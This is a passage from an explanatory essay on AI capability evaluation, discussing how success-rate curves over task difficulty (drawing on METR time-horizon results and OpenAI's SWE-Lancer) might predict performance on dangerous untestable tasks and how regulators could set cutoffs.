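According to Voudouris and colleagues, a major advantage of curves is that evaluators can use them to predict performance on tasks that are too dangerous to test or whose answers no human could check. Engineers don't have to break every piece of a material to estimate how much load it can bear. Similarly, an evaluator could measure how a model performs on increasingly long chains of harmless steps, then predict how it would do on a dangerous task with the same demands.

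This would be very valuable, but it would only work if evaluators found demands that have the same effect on harmless and dangerous tasks. METR's results on computer use suggest that human time is not such a demand. A plausible measure of difficulty can also fail to predict success at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success, though better-paid jobs presumably take engineers longer. An evaluator should therefore check her curve's predictions on some harder but safe tasks before relying on it for tasks she can't test.

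A curve is more clearly useful within the tested range, because readers who can tolerate different failure rates can use the same one. On METR's original figures, someone who needs 80% success could give Opus 4.5 tasks of up to 27 minutes, while someone who needs 90% could give it tasks of up to about 7 minutes. Neither needs the evaluator to decide whether Opus 4.5 is "able" to write software, but both need their own tasks to resemble METR's.

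A curve thus removes the arbitrary cutoff from the definition of ability, but a regulator who has to approve or forbid a model still needs to set two cutoffs, one for the level of demand and one for the success rate. If her rule covers models that succeed at least half the time on four-hour tasks, then by their curves it covers Opus 4.5 but not GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If it covers models that succeed at least 80% of the time on half-hour tasks, it covers only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of the two.
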